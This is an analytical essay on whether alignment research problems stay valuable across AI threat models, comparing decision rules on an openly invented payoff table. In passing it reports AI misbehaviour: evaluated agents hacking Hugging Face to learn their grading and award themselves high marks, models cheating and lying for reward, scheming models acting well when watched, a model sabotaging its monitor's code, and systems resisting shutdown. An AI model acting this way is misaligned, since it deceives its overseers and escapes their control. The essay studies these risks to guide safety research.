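# Whether any alignment research problems are robustly valuable across threat models

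## Threat models and the research meant to counter them

Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems, including very capable ones, to pursue what their developers or users intend. Most of it now deals with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make these models in two broad stages. They first train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict huge quantities of text. Then they adjust it further by rewarding outputs that people or automatic graders score highly. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the process as closer to growing something than to building it.

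AI systems get harder to check as they improve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the technical alignment problem by comparing it to chess, where a grandmaster sees a novice's bad moves at once but a novice has little chance of seeing a grandmaster's. It argues that if people build a system far more competent than human experts, and its goals conflict with theirs, the consequences could be dire and people may not notice the problem in time.

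Alignment researchers mostly accept this, but they disagree about threat models. A threat model is a specific account of how AI leads to catastrophe, including what the system does, why it does it, and why nobody stops it. Someone who expects terrorists to use a model will want safeguards against misuse, while someone who expects the model itself to deceive its developers will want ways to detect the deception.

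Researchers have to choose which safeguards to work on before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an evidence dilemma in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI. Waiting may not help much because, as Anthropic warned, the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until somebody builds a very powerful system.

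The probabilities don't settle the choice either. Paul Christiano co-invented the standard method of training models on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high", but said he knew of no quantitative model or class of comparable events that could distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% one.

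### Five threat models

Official lists of AI risks categorize them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and they set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them. Arguments about which alignment research to do depend on a slightly finer division, because people who all use the word "misalignment" can expect quite different failures.

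**Misuse of obedient models.** The model does what a user asks, and the user means harm. Amodei imagines a data centre holding a country of geniuses who follow instructions like mercenaries. Biology worries him most. The few people with the skill to make and release a plague tend to have careers and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to kill at random lacks the skill. A model that walked the loner through the work step by step would supply the missing skill without malfunctioning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think that misaligned AI could be catastrophic but that an aligned general AI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. There is more evidence for misuse than for most of the other dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places it among the risks already more pronounced in model capabilities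 and recorded incidents, and cites an expert consensus of April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise biological misuse requires.

**Models that learn to satisfy the measure.** Developers reward what a grader can check, and what a grader can check is rarely the whole of what they want. A coding model that earns its reward when the tests pass can write correct code, or it can tamper with the tests. Christiano's claim in Christiano and Wiblin is that present methods produce models that go after high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. ("Want" is his shorthand. The argument needs only the behaviour.)

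In July 2026, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), a newspaper account of Christiano's lecture, adds that within a week the agents controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high marks. Christiano asks what the same fault would do in the systems of 2028. People can lower a score or switch off the machine earning it, so a capable enough system that seeks high scores has a reason to get them out of the way. The July agents did not go that far. On his reading, they did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

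An older and slower version of this worry involves no hacking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes Christiano's 2019 warning that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

**Scheming.** A scheming model behaves well while people observe it so that it can pursue other goals later. In lecture slides, Evans compares this to children learning to lie. A model might similarly learn to say what looks nice to humans and conceal bad intentions. If a scheming model passes every test its developers can devise, including traps that tempt it to misbehave, the company may give it broad access to company computers because of that good record. Scheming differs from gaming a measure because a better grader takes away the reward for gaming, but a schemer will do well under the better grader too.

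The evidence so far is suggestive but incomplete. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests as tests, and that when researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it treat a situation as real, it behaved worse. These findings make a clean test result hard to trust. They do not show that a model has a hidden long-term goal, since it could simply have learned to behave better when tested.

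Researchers also disagree about how consistently misaligned a dangerous model would have to be. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani is about 90% confident that today's systems already try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He still thinks the rare exceptions could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt attributes most of the risk to systems that always have large unintended goals.

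Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term **sharp left turn** in 2022 for a point where a system's abilities generalise widely and its alignment does not. In his example, an invented company called OpenMind trains its AI in video games and simulations. The system follows objectives given in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, stops strip-mining in Minecraft when trained to, and gives the right answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes good at things far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Its skills carry over, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and nobody stops it because it passed every earlier test. Soares's model for this is human evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but produced a species that uses contraception.

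Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. The nearest recent statement comes from Christiano. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that people would quite likely lose control at some point in a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. The two claims overlap, but Soares does not think self-improvement is needed.

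Google DeepMind's researchers plan on nearly the opposite. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort put into them, so developers can find their mistakes by testing as they go. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. The same split appears in responses to Amodei. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi complains that Amodei's essay deals only with modest gains in capability, up to the "country of geniuses", as if progress mostly stopped there.

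**Harm from many systems together.** In this threat model, harm may occur even if each AI system does what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a consumer in a rich country who can rely on buying coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because other people need her work. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to supply what workers want. Similarly, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little need to keep its citizens content. Nobody stops this drift because firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't, and the winners then use their money to influence policy and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems are not sufficient to prevent this, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

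*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two of these gradual scenarios, one from Kulveit's group and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It characterizes such scenarios by their assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence shrinks. This assumption is fair to question, but a long stall in AI progress would also weaken most of the other threat models.

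The five can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. People can also explain the same event in several ways. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community has largely treated the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment, while they seek a position between that community's view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

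### The research lines

Six lines of research come up again and again in arguments about what to work on.

- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, as opposed to its outputs alone; Amodei likens it to opening a watch that still ticks and finding the part that is about to fail.
- Research on training traces which data and which rewards produce which behaviour, and how a trained habit carries over to new situations.
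- Honesty research looks for ways to make a model's statements match what it internally represents as true, and ways to detect when they do not.
- Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and working out how far such tests deserve belief.
- Better supervision, usually called scalable or amplified oversight, uses AI assistance to help people judge work that is too difficult or too plentiful for them to judge alone.
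- The theory of agents is an attempt to understand, mostly on paper, what it takes to point any highly capable system at a chosen goal.

### One problem, two researchers

Researchers who worry most about a terrorist using an obedient model and those who worry most about a scheming model may disagree about most policy questions, yet both can support interpretability research. The plan by Shah and colleagues uses it against both threats. To counter misuse, a monitor that watches for dangerous users can draw on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. To counter misalignment, interpretability is meant to strengthen the other defences.

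Researchers with different threat models may want different things from the same line of research. One who worries about misuse might be satisfied with a detector for requests about pathogens that takes little compute to run and is trained on many known examples. One who worries about deceptive models needs to find out whether a model is "playing along", in Anthropic's phrase, when there may be no confirmed example to train on and the model may have learned to hide the signs. A very good pathogen detector could be of little help with that. A researcher who worries about gradual disempowerment would ask how either project helps in a world where every system already obeys its owner.

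The question is whether any research problem is valuable across threat models, or whether people with different fears are only using the same name for different problems. Work on a problem might even do harm under some threat models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that follows instructions better also follows bad instructions better. They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid this.

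The answer matters most directly to people choosing a career. Becoming skilled in one of these lines of research takes years, and Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so many people will get one choice, perhaps two. If some problems are valuable whichever threat is real, a newcomer can work on one of those and put off deciding between threat models. Otherwise, she has to form a view on threat models first, which is hard to do well early in a career.

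A research team has a related difficulty because its members share computing power and tools but often disagree about the danger. They can work together on a problem they all have reason to care about without settling the disagreement, but it may be one that none of them would have put first.

A funder can pay for several lines of research at once, so it has less need for one that works against every threat. It still has to decide how to split its money between general-purpose work and narrow work against a single danger, and the record of any one method is little help. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

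## What it means for a research problem to be robustly valuable

Researchers often defend a line of work by calling it "robustly good", meaning roughly that it should be useful whichever threat model turns out to be true. The phrase can mean several things: that the work would help at least a little whatever the danger is, that no other work would help more, or that it would do enough even in the worst case. It can also mean that the work does well on average and that its value doesn't vary much between threat models. Some people instead mean that many different plans for making AI safe need the same piece of work, which is a claim about plans rather than threat models.

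A research problem can fit one of these descriptions and not another, so two people who haven't said which one they mean can argue about whether interpretability is robustly valuable without disagreeing about any fact.

Planners of reservoirs and flood defences face the same problem. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) addresses "deep uncertainty", where the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or what will happen to it. The planners can list possible futures but can't say how likely each one is, so they look for a robust option. Every formula for robustness needs a set of options, a measure of performance and a set of scenarios, but the formulas differ in how they score an option. Some use its worst performance, some its average or spread, some its distance from the best option in each scenario, and some the number of scenarios in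 which it meets a threshold.

Whether the choice of robustness formula matters depends on the options and scenarios being compared. McPhail and colleagues mention a 2007 comparison by Lempert and Collins in which three approaches gave similar results, but also a 2015 one by Herman and colleagues in which the formula could significantly change the option chosen.

### An invented payoff table

For alignment, the options are research problems, the scenarios are threat models, and performance is the amount of risk removed. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the claims differ.

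| Research problem | Misuse | Gaming the measure | Sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse safeguards | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Better supervision | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Theory of stable goals | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each number is how many percentage points the chance of catastrophe would fall if the threat model at the top of its column were true and researchers solved the problem at the start of its row. For example, if people using obedient models had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the 6 means that good safeguards would lower it to 14%.

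Model understanding covers interpretability and research on how training shapes behaviour. Misuse safeguards are filters and monitors that stop users from getting dangerous help. Better supervision is also called scalable oversight. The theory of stable goals is the part of agent theory about how a system's goals could persist through a large gain in its abilities. The table has no columns for scheming or harm from many systems, to keep it small.

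The zeros matter a lot. Better supervision gets a zero against a sharp left turn because, in Soares's story, the system passes every check before its abilities jump. A reader who thinks supervision would catch the jump early can replace the zero with a 2, and some of what follows will change. The table also leaves out how hard each problem is and how many people already work on it, which a funder would need to know.

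The **breadth** of a research problem is the number of threat models in its row of the table against which a solution helps by some minimum amount. With a minimum of one point, model understanding has a breadth of three, misuse safeguards and better supervision have two, and the theory of stable goals has one. A problem's **decisiveness** against a particular threat model, shown in a single cell, is how much a solution would lower the chance of catastrophe if that threat model is true. The theory of stable goals is highly decisive if a sharp left turn is coming and useless otherwise. Model understanding is the broadest problem in the table, but for every threat model some other problem is more decisive.

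The definitions allow a problem to be both broad and decisive, with scores of, say, 7, 7 and 6. One reason to doubt that many such problems exist is the argument in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability often tries to serve too many objectives at once, and that researchers would do better to pursue each one directly. If that is right, model understanding gets middling scores because its effort is split three ways.

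The same tool sometimes serves two purposes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team works on probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations as it runs. Probes take little extra compute because the model already produces these activations. The team expects better probes to help both contain possibly misaligned models and prevent catastrophic misuse. But it also says that simple ways of using probes to detect deception have serious conceptual problems, so it is easier to apply probes to both threats than to make them reliable against both.

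### Five meanings of "robustly good"

The weakest claim is that a problem has a positive payoff under every threat model. This is true only of model understanding, since every other row contains a zero. The payoff can be arbitrarily small, but a single negative payoff makes the claim false, and negative payoffs are possible. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about models becoming better at following bad instructions, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raises the possibility that successful interpretability could also make models more capable.

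A much stronger claim is that one problem is the best choice under every threat model. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. If one problem dominated all the others, researchers could choose it without estimating which threat is real. No row in the table dominates any other, so researchers can't rule out even one problem without making some judgement about the threats.

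People confuse these two claims. "Interpretability helps whichever of us is right" means only that the payoff is positive. "So we should all work on interpretability" requires something close to dominance, or else a reason to hedge. In the table, a researcher who is sure that misuse is the danger would remove 6 points by working on safeguards and only 2 by working on model understanding. The positive payoff from model understanding alone gives her no reason to switch.

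A research problem can be the best option under every threat model without having a positive payoff under all of them. Suppose misuse safeguards and better supervision were the only existing problems. A new problem worth 8, 8 and 0 across three threat models would dominate both, even though it would do nothing about the third, a sharp left turn.

Someone who fears disaster may care most that a problem has an acceptable worst case, and which problems qualify depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. If a problem must remove at least one point under every threat model, only model understanding qualifies, and if it must remove two, none do. If a planner will accept a zero because another team is covering that danger, all four qualify.

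The effect is even plainer if we count the threat models where a problem clears the bar, as some of McPhail and colleagues' formulas do. With the bar at one point, model understanding comes first because it clears the bar in all three columns. If we raise the bar to five points without changing the research, model understanding comes last because it clears the bar in none, while each of the other problems clears it in one. The maximin rule, which chooses the problem with the highest worst payoff, needs no bar but has its own difficulties.

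Robustly valuable can also mean having a high average payoff with little spread. If the three columns are weighted equally, better supervision has the highest average, about 2.7 points, followed by misuse safeguards at 2.3, model understanding at 2 and the theory of stable goals at 1.7. Model understanding ranks third but has by far the smallest spread, with two points between its best and worst results, compared with five or more for the others. Using this definition requires deciding how much average payoff to give up for a smaller spread. Weighting the columns equally is also a guess about how likely each threat is.

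Being useful to many plans is different from being useful across threat models, because several plans can target the same threat. Suppose one group plans to train bad behaviour out of models, another plans to monitor models in use, and a third plans to hold back any model that fails a safety test. All three would benefit from tests that models can't recognise as tests. But if all three are worried about models that game their scores, the better tests address only one threat model. Conversely, a single plan for monitoring models closely can help against several threats. John Wentworth's term "robust bottleneck" describes usefulness across plans, since it means a subproblem that blocks many different plans. A payoff table can't show this kind of usefulness because it has columns for threats but none for plans.

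### Robust against which threats?

All the claims about threat models depend on which threat models are on the list. If somebody added a column for harm that many systems cause together, a reader who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that aligning individual systems isn't enough to prevent it might put zero, or near zero, in all four rows. Model understanding would then no longer help under every threat model, even though the research itself hadn't changed.

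Splitting a column has an equally odd effect. If someone replaces misuse with separate columns for biological attacks, cyberattacks and mass persuasion, and copies the old misuse scores into each, misuse safeguards go from helping against two of three threat models to helping against four of five. Their average score rises from 2.3 to 3.8 while that of better supervision falls from 2.7 to 2, so misuse safeguards overtake better supervision. Official lists of AI risks already divide the subject differently, so any ranking that weights columns equally will partly reflect how finely each list's writers divided the dangers they know best.

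Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety is a real counterpart to the payoff table. The reviewers sort the field into research agendas and, for most of them, record which alignment problems the agenda could help with and whether it targets the average case, a pessimistic case or the worst case. They describe their review as shallow, having spent about two hours on each entry.

The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives the number of agendas that address each of 13 problems. The problems come from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad and describe one view of the field, which the reviewers call orthodox. Three problems account for 79 of the 128 entries: goals that carry over wrongly to new situations (29), superintelligence that can fool human supervisors (26), and the difficulty of specifying human values (24). No agenda addresses the possibility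 that any sufficient plan would be too complex for people to check.

These entries measure something like breadth, although the columns are obstacles to alignment and not threat models. They don't measure decisiveness, because they only record whether a problem is listed for an agenda. The target case is a slightly better guide to that. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has three problems listed and targets the average case, while reverse-engineering a model's internal computations has two and targets the worst case. Counting entries would favor monitoring for someone unsure of the danger, but the reviewers think that reverse-engineering aims at a harder situation. Neither label shows whether either agenda would succeed in that situation.

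Arb Research leaves misuse out of its scope, which affects its entry for safeguards. The reviewers write that safeguards help monitor for misuse, but the problems they list for safeguards are that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors and that a confined AI might escape. Misuse isn't among the 13 problems, so what is arguably the main benefit of safeguards goes uncounted.

### Awkward cases

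Suppose somebody rewrites the confusing manual for a software library that most alignment researchers use. Each of them saves a few hours, and the risk of catastrophe falls by perhaps a hundredth of a point under every threat model. The rewrite has a positive payoff everywhere with no spread, and it serves any number of plans, but nobody would call it a research priority. A problem that removes no risk anywhere also has no spread, which is one reason to distrust low spread as a goal by itself. The definition of breadth includes a minimum to rule out such cases. A table that leaves out the time required can't show that the rewrite may still be worth doing because it takes only an afternoon.

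Other work helps under every threat model, but only if something else succeeds. Google DeepMind's team puts some of its own research in this category. It doesn't expect interpretability to solve safety alone, but it hopes to fix weaknesses in other people's methods. One weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which Amodei reported in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If researchers can suppress it from inside the model, existing tests remain useful. Model diffing compares a model before and after safety training to find out what the training changed. Neither technique reduces risk unless someone has a useful test or a useful kind of safety training.

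Such work is hard to separate into rows. Suppose that model diffing removes nothing by itself, better supervision removes 7 points, and the two together remove 9. The extra 2 points come from combining them. If both groups of researchers claim those points in their funding applications, a funder who adds up the claims will count them twice.

It may also be hard to measure how much a research problem adds. The team's example is AI control, which tries to get useful work from models that might be misaligned without letting them do serious harm. Researchers can test a control scheme by having a model try to defeat it and measuring how often it succeeds. But when the scheme includes an interpretability technique, the team sees no robust way to measure end to end how much that technique contributes. So a problem may look broad because it supports many methods, yet have the least certain numbers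 in the table.

Some research only changes what people know. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of the Arb Research survey, the entry for capability and safety evaluations lists "none" under the alignment problems they could help with. The entry compares evaluations to a barometer, which can't stop a storm, and describes their purpose as keeping AI companies and regulators informed about which security measures they already need. Taken literally, this means evaluations would score zero under every threat model.

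A row of zeros seems wrong, though, because tests can change what gets funded. Suppose a funder is paying for misuse safeguards when the real danger is gaming the measure. Her money can remove 1 point, but it can remove 7 if good tests persuade her to pay for better supervision instead. The 6 extra points depend on the tests, her willingness to move the money, and somebody being able to do the supervision research. If she would have paid for safeguards whatever the tests found, the tests were worth nothing to her.

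Google DeepMind's team makes a similar case for studying misbehaviour. If a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it, it might be scheming or it might be confused. A small fix may be enough for confusion, but if the model was scheming, the company needs to raise the alarm and convince other people with strong evidence. The team argues that this research is valuable even to somebody who is pessimistic about alignment and wants AI progress to slow or stop, because good evidence helps people respond properly to a warning, although it isn't sufficient by itself. This is a reasonable argument that the research is useful across many plans, including plans that call for no further alignment research. It doesn't extend to every threat model, because a danger that gives no warning leaves nothing to study.

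### "Robustly useful settings" at Google DeepMind

The same team uses its own version of this idea to choose some of its projects. It looks for what it calls a robustly useful setting, an area that seems a good analogy to some aspect of future models and where the team can see several somewhat plausible ways for the work to help. A setting can be a phenomenon to study or a kind of method to build. Examples include interpreting models that reason at length before answering, discovering unusual behaviour, and model diffing. The team chooses its other projects by starting from an account of how the work would reduce risk and looking for the problems that stand in the way.

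For a project in such a setting, the team requires at least one somewhat plausible story of how it will help, though not a confident one, and wants researchers to keep that story in mind when they decide what to do next. In return, it hopes the work has a good chance of staying useful as the team learns more and changes its plans.

Of the five meanings, this one is closest to usefulness to many plans. In one respect it is the weakest claim of the five, because nobody has to check the work against a list of threat models or show that it does enough in the worst case. It also concerns where to begin, not which problem to solve. A researcher could spend a year on long-reasoning models, which the team considers a good setting, and solve nothing that any plan needs.

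The condition about analogy matters because the different ways the work could help may all depend on it. Several of them may succeed if dangerous systems resemble today's, but all may fail if those systems don't, as in a sharp left turn. Having many ways to help therefore gives less protection than it seems to when they all rest on one assumption.

The team faces a mild form of this problem. It thinks the field will probably move to models that reason in vectors, lists of numbers that people can't read, and that this would break the monitoring of written reasoning. It considers finding a replacement a high priority, but it can't tell which of today's experimental vector-based models resemble the ones that will matter, so it doubts that researchers can do very much useful work on them yet.

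It also recommends some applied work, arguing that a group that kept making current models safer for real users would probably have done something valuable by the time very powerful AI arrived, even if many of today's ideas about the danger are wrong. The team calls this a diversifying bet. It is the closest thing here to robustness against threats that nobody has listed, but it holds only as far as improvements to current models carry over to later ones.

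## Choosing by expected value, by worst case and by minimax regret

No row of the invented payoff table dominates the others, so choosing a research problem from it requires a rule for weighing a gain under one threat model against a loss under another. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) writes that decision theorists agree on discarding any option that another one dominates, and that the hard part is choosing among the rest. Manski, who studies how doctors and governments should act when the evidence fits several theories, describes three prominent rules for making that choice.

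Choosing by **expected value** means multiplying each option's payoff under each threat model by that threat model's probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. The rule requires a probability for every threat model. It dates from the 1700s and is the oldest of the rules.

**Maximin** needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst payoff is highest.

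**Minimax regret**, like the worst-case rule, doesn't need probabilities for the threat models. If w(c, s) is the payoff of option c under threat model s, then the regret of c under s is the best payoff any option gets there minus c's own, or max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s). The rule picks the option whose largest regret across the threat models is smallest.

### The rules applied to the table

Suppose a funder assigns a probability of 0.3 to misuse, 0.5 to gaming the measure and 0.2 to a sharp left turn. Each cell below gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

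| Research problem | Misuse | Gaming the measure | Sharp left turn | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 2 (4) | 3 (4) | 1 (4) | 2.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Misuse safeguards | 6 (0) | 1 (6) | 0 (5) | 2.3 | 0 | 6 |
| Better supervision | 1 (5) | 7 (0) | 0 (5) | 3.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Theory of stable goals | 0 (6) | 0 (7) | 5 (0) | 1.0 | 0 | 7 |

Better supervision has the highest expected value, at 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.8. Model understanding is the best choice under maximin because it is the only row without a zero. It is also the best choice under minimax regret because it is never more than 4 points below the best option for a threat model, while every other row is at least 5 points below under at least one threat model.

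Maximin and minimax regret, which don't use probabilities, both favour the broad problem, but their agreement counts for less than it seems to. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) points out that the two rules generally differ, except in special cases such as when the best achievable result is the same in every state. The best payoffs here are 6, 7 and 5, which is close to that special case.

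Both results also depend on the individual scores in the table. If better supervision scores 2 against a sharp left turn instead of the debatable zero, it ties with model understanding under maximin, each with a worst-case score of 1. Model understanding is still the better choice under minimax regret, with a maximum regret of 4 compared with 5 for better supervision.

### The case for each rule

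The standard argument for expected value comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 listed conditions that a consistent pattern of choices should meet. He proved that a person meets them exactly when she acts as if she were maximising expected value for some set of probabilities. Manski cautions that such a theorem can be used to interpret choices but not to guide them. Its probabilities are a mathematical construct and need not match the world, so a funder could meet all of Savage's conditions with nonsensical probabilities.

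A funder may also need less precise probabilities than choosing by expected value seems to require. If she puts the sharp left turn at 20%, better supervision has the highest expected value until the probability of misuse passes about 44%. If she puts misuse at 30%, better supervision stays ahead until the probability of the sharp left turn passes about 43%. Her best choice could therefore change within a range as wide as the one Christiano described, 10% to 50%, but not within a range of 15% to 25%.

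Maximin selects the option with the largest guaranteed reduction in risk, but it ignores how well each option does outside its worst case. If better supervision removed 70 points of risk from gaming the measure instead of 7, maximin would still select model understanding. It also ranks the rewritten software manual, which removes a hundredth of a point under every threat model, above better supervision.

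Economists have proved general versions of this complaint. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a planner deciding whether to replace an existing policy with a new one. If the new policy might be no better than the old one, then ignoring all the data and keeping the old policy is a maximin choice. The paper calls this ultra-pessimism and traces the worry to Savage in 1951. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds that a maximin planner who learns from votes how people compare two policies also keeps the status quo, regardless of how people vote.

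Maximin's choice also depends on whether it uses the risk removed or the risk remaining. The table records how much risk each research problem removes, but someone who fears the worst presumably cares about how much remains. If the chance of catastrophe without any of this research were 20% under misuse, 30% under gaming the measure and 60% under a sharp left turn, model understanding would leave 18%, 27% and 59%. The theory of stable goals would leave 20%, 30% and 55%. The highest remaining risk would be 55% for the theory, 59% for model understanding and 60% for the other two, so maximin would switch from the broadest problem in the table to the narrowest. The regrets don't change, because subtracting each payoff from the same starting risk preserves the gaps within a column.

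*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) discusses cases like this, using the example of a firm whose highest possible profit in a recession is lower than its lowest possible profit in a boom. Maximin then compares the firm's options only by their profits in the recession. In the remaining-risk version of the table, the sharp left turn corresponds to the recession, because even its best outcome, 55%, is worse than every outcome in the other columns.

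Minimax regret avoids that problem. Savage also proposed this rule, in 1951, three years before he argued for expected value. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* gives the main reason to use it, which is that an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state. Many people seem to mean roughly this by "robustly valuable". Model understanding isn't close to the best choice in any column, though. Its maximum regret is 4, when the best payoffs are 5 to 7, and minimax regret favors it only because every alternative has a higher maximum regret.

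### Dividing the effort

All of this assumes that someone must put all their resources into one problem, but Manski's best-known argument for minimax regret concerns a planner who can divide resources among several options.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments. Only one works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy, but splitting the population limits how bad a mistake can be.

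Minimax regret turns this into a formula. With two options, each gets a share of effort proportional to how much a planner could lose by leaving it out. If the only options are misuse safeguards and better supervision, and only the first two columns count, a planner could lose 5 points by leaving out safeguards and 6 by leaving out supervision. Supervision therefore gets 6/11 of the effort, about 55%. The largest regret is then about 2.7 points, compared with 5 for supervision alone.

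The full table works the same way with more algebra. Assume that a problem which gets a third of the effort delivers a third of its payoff, so that returns don't diminish. Let a, b and c be the shares for safeguards, supervision and theory. The best division makes the regret equal in all three columns:

6 − 6a − b = 7 − a − 7b = 5 − 5c, with a + b + c = 1.

The solution is a = 31.25%, b = 42.7% and c = 26.0%.

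| Threat model | Payoff of the split | Best single payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 × 0.3125 + 1 × 0.427 = 2.30 | 6 | 3.70 |
| Gaming the measure | 1 × 0.3125 + 7 × 0.427 = 3.30 | 7 | 3.70 |
| Sharp left turn | 5 × 0.260 = 1.30 | 5 | 3.70 |

The split gives no money to model understanding. Adding any would raise the largest regret, because the split already scores 0.30 points higher than model understanding in every column. A funder who can divide the money therefore has no reason to fund model understanding, even though it wins under two of the three rules when she must choose a single problem.

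Model understanding is never the best choice by expected value, whatever the probabilities. The split between the specialised problems always has a higher expected value than model understanding, and a split can't have a higher expected value than its best component, so at least one specialised problem always beats model understanding.

Maximin also gives no money to the broad problem, model understanding. Its best split is 31% for safeguards, 26% for supervision and 43% for theory, which yields about 2.14 points under every threat model, while model understanding guarantees only 1. The largest share goes to theory under maximin, because theory needs more money to produce the same number of points, but to supervision under minimax regret, because there is most to lose there.

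A newcomer choosing a career can't diversify as a funder can. Manski makes the same point about an x-pox patient, who can't diversify her own treatment although her community can. A researcher who can learn only one specialism and follows minimax regret would choose model understanding. That choice is sound for each researcher individually, but if everyone makes it, the field gets payoffs of 2, 3 and 1 in this table, when it could have had 2.30, 3.30 and 1.30 by sending people into different specialisms. The newcomer could copy the field's split by drawing lots in the same proportions, but few people would choose a career that way.

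The best split depends on the assumed payoffs, which limits how far it can be trusted. If model understanding's payoff against misuse rises from 2 to 3, the best split becomes 71.4% model understanding, 16.7% supervision and 11.9% theory, with nothing for safeguards. The payoffs are then 3 × 0.714 + 0.167 = 2.31 under misuse, 3 × 0.714 + 7 × 0.167 = 3.31 under gaming, and 0.714 + 5 × 0.119 = 1.31 under a sharp left turn. The largest regret falls only from 3.70 to 3.69.

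So the recommendation reverses, but following it improves the result by less than a hundredth of a point. The change is also abrupt. The best split contains no model understanding if the payoff is 2.96 and 72% model understanding if it is 2.97. Nobody can estimate the effect of interpretability research on the risk of a plague that accurately. It is safer to conclude that several very different divisions of effort are about equally good on this table, including putting everything into the broad problem, which is 0.30 points worse.

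Manski's second reason for dividing a population is that the planner learns from the results. In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under its current curriculum, but the average under a new one could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Minimax regret gives the new curriculum to (4 − 2.7) / 4, or 32.5%, of pupils. Each year's results narrow the range, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

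This works less well for alignment research. A year of work on supervision can show how good the techniques are, which helps fill in a cell of the payoff table. It is much less likely to show whether a sharp left turn is coming, which is what the funder most needs to know.

### New rows and new columns

In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, John Milnor (1951) studied the general conditions, or axioms, that different rules like these satisfy. Puppe and Schlag restate his conditions, several of which are useful checks on a ranking of research problems.

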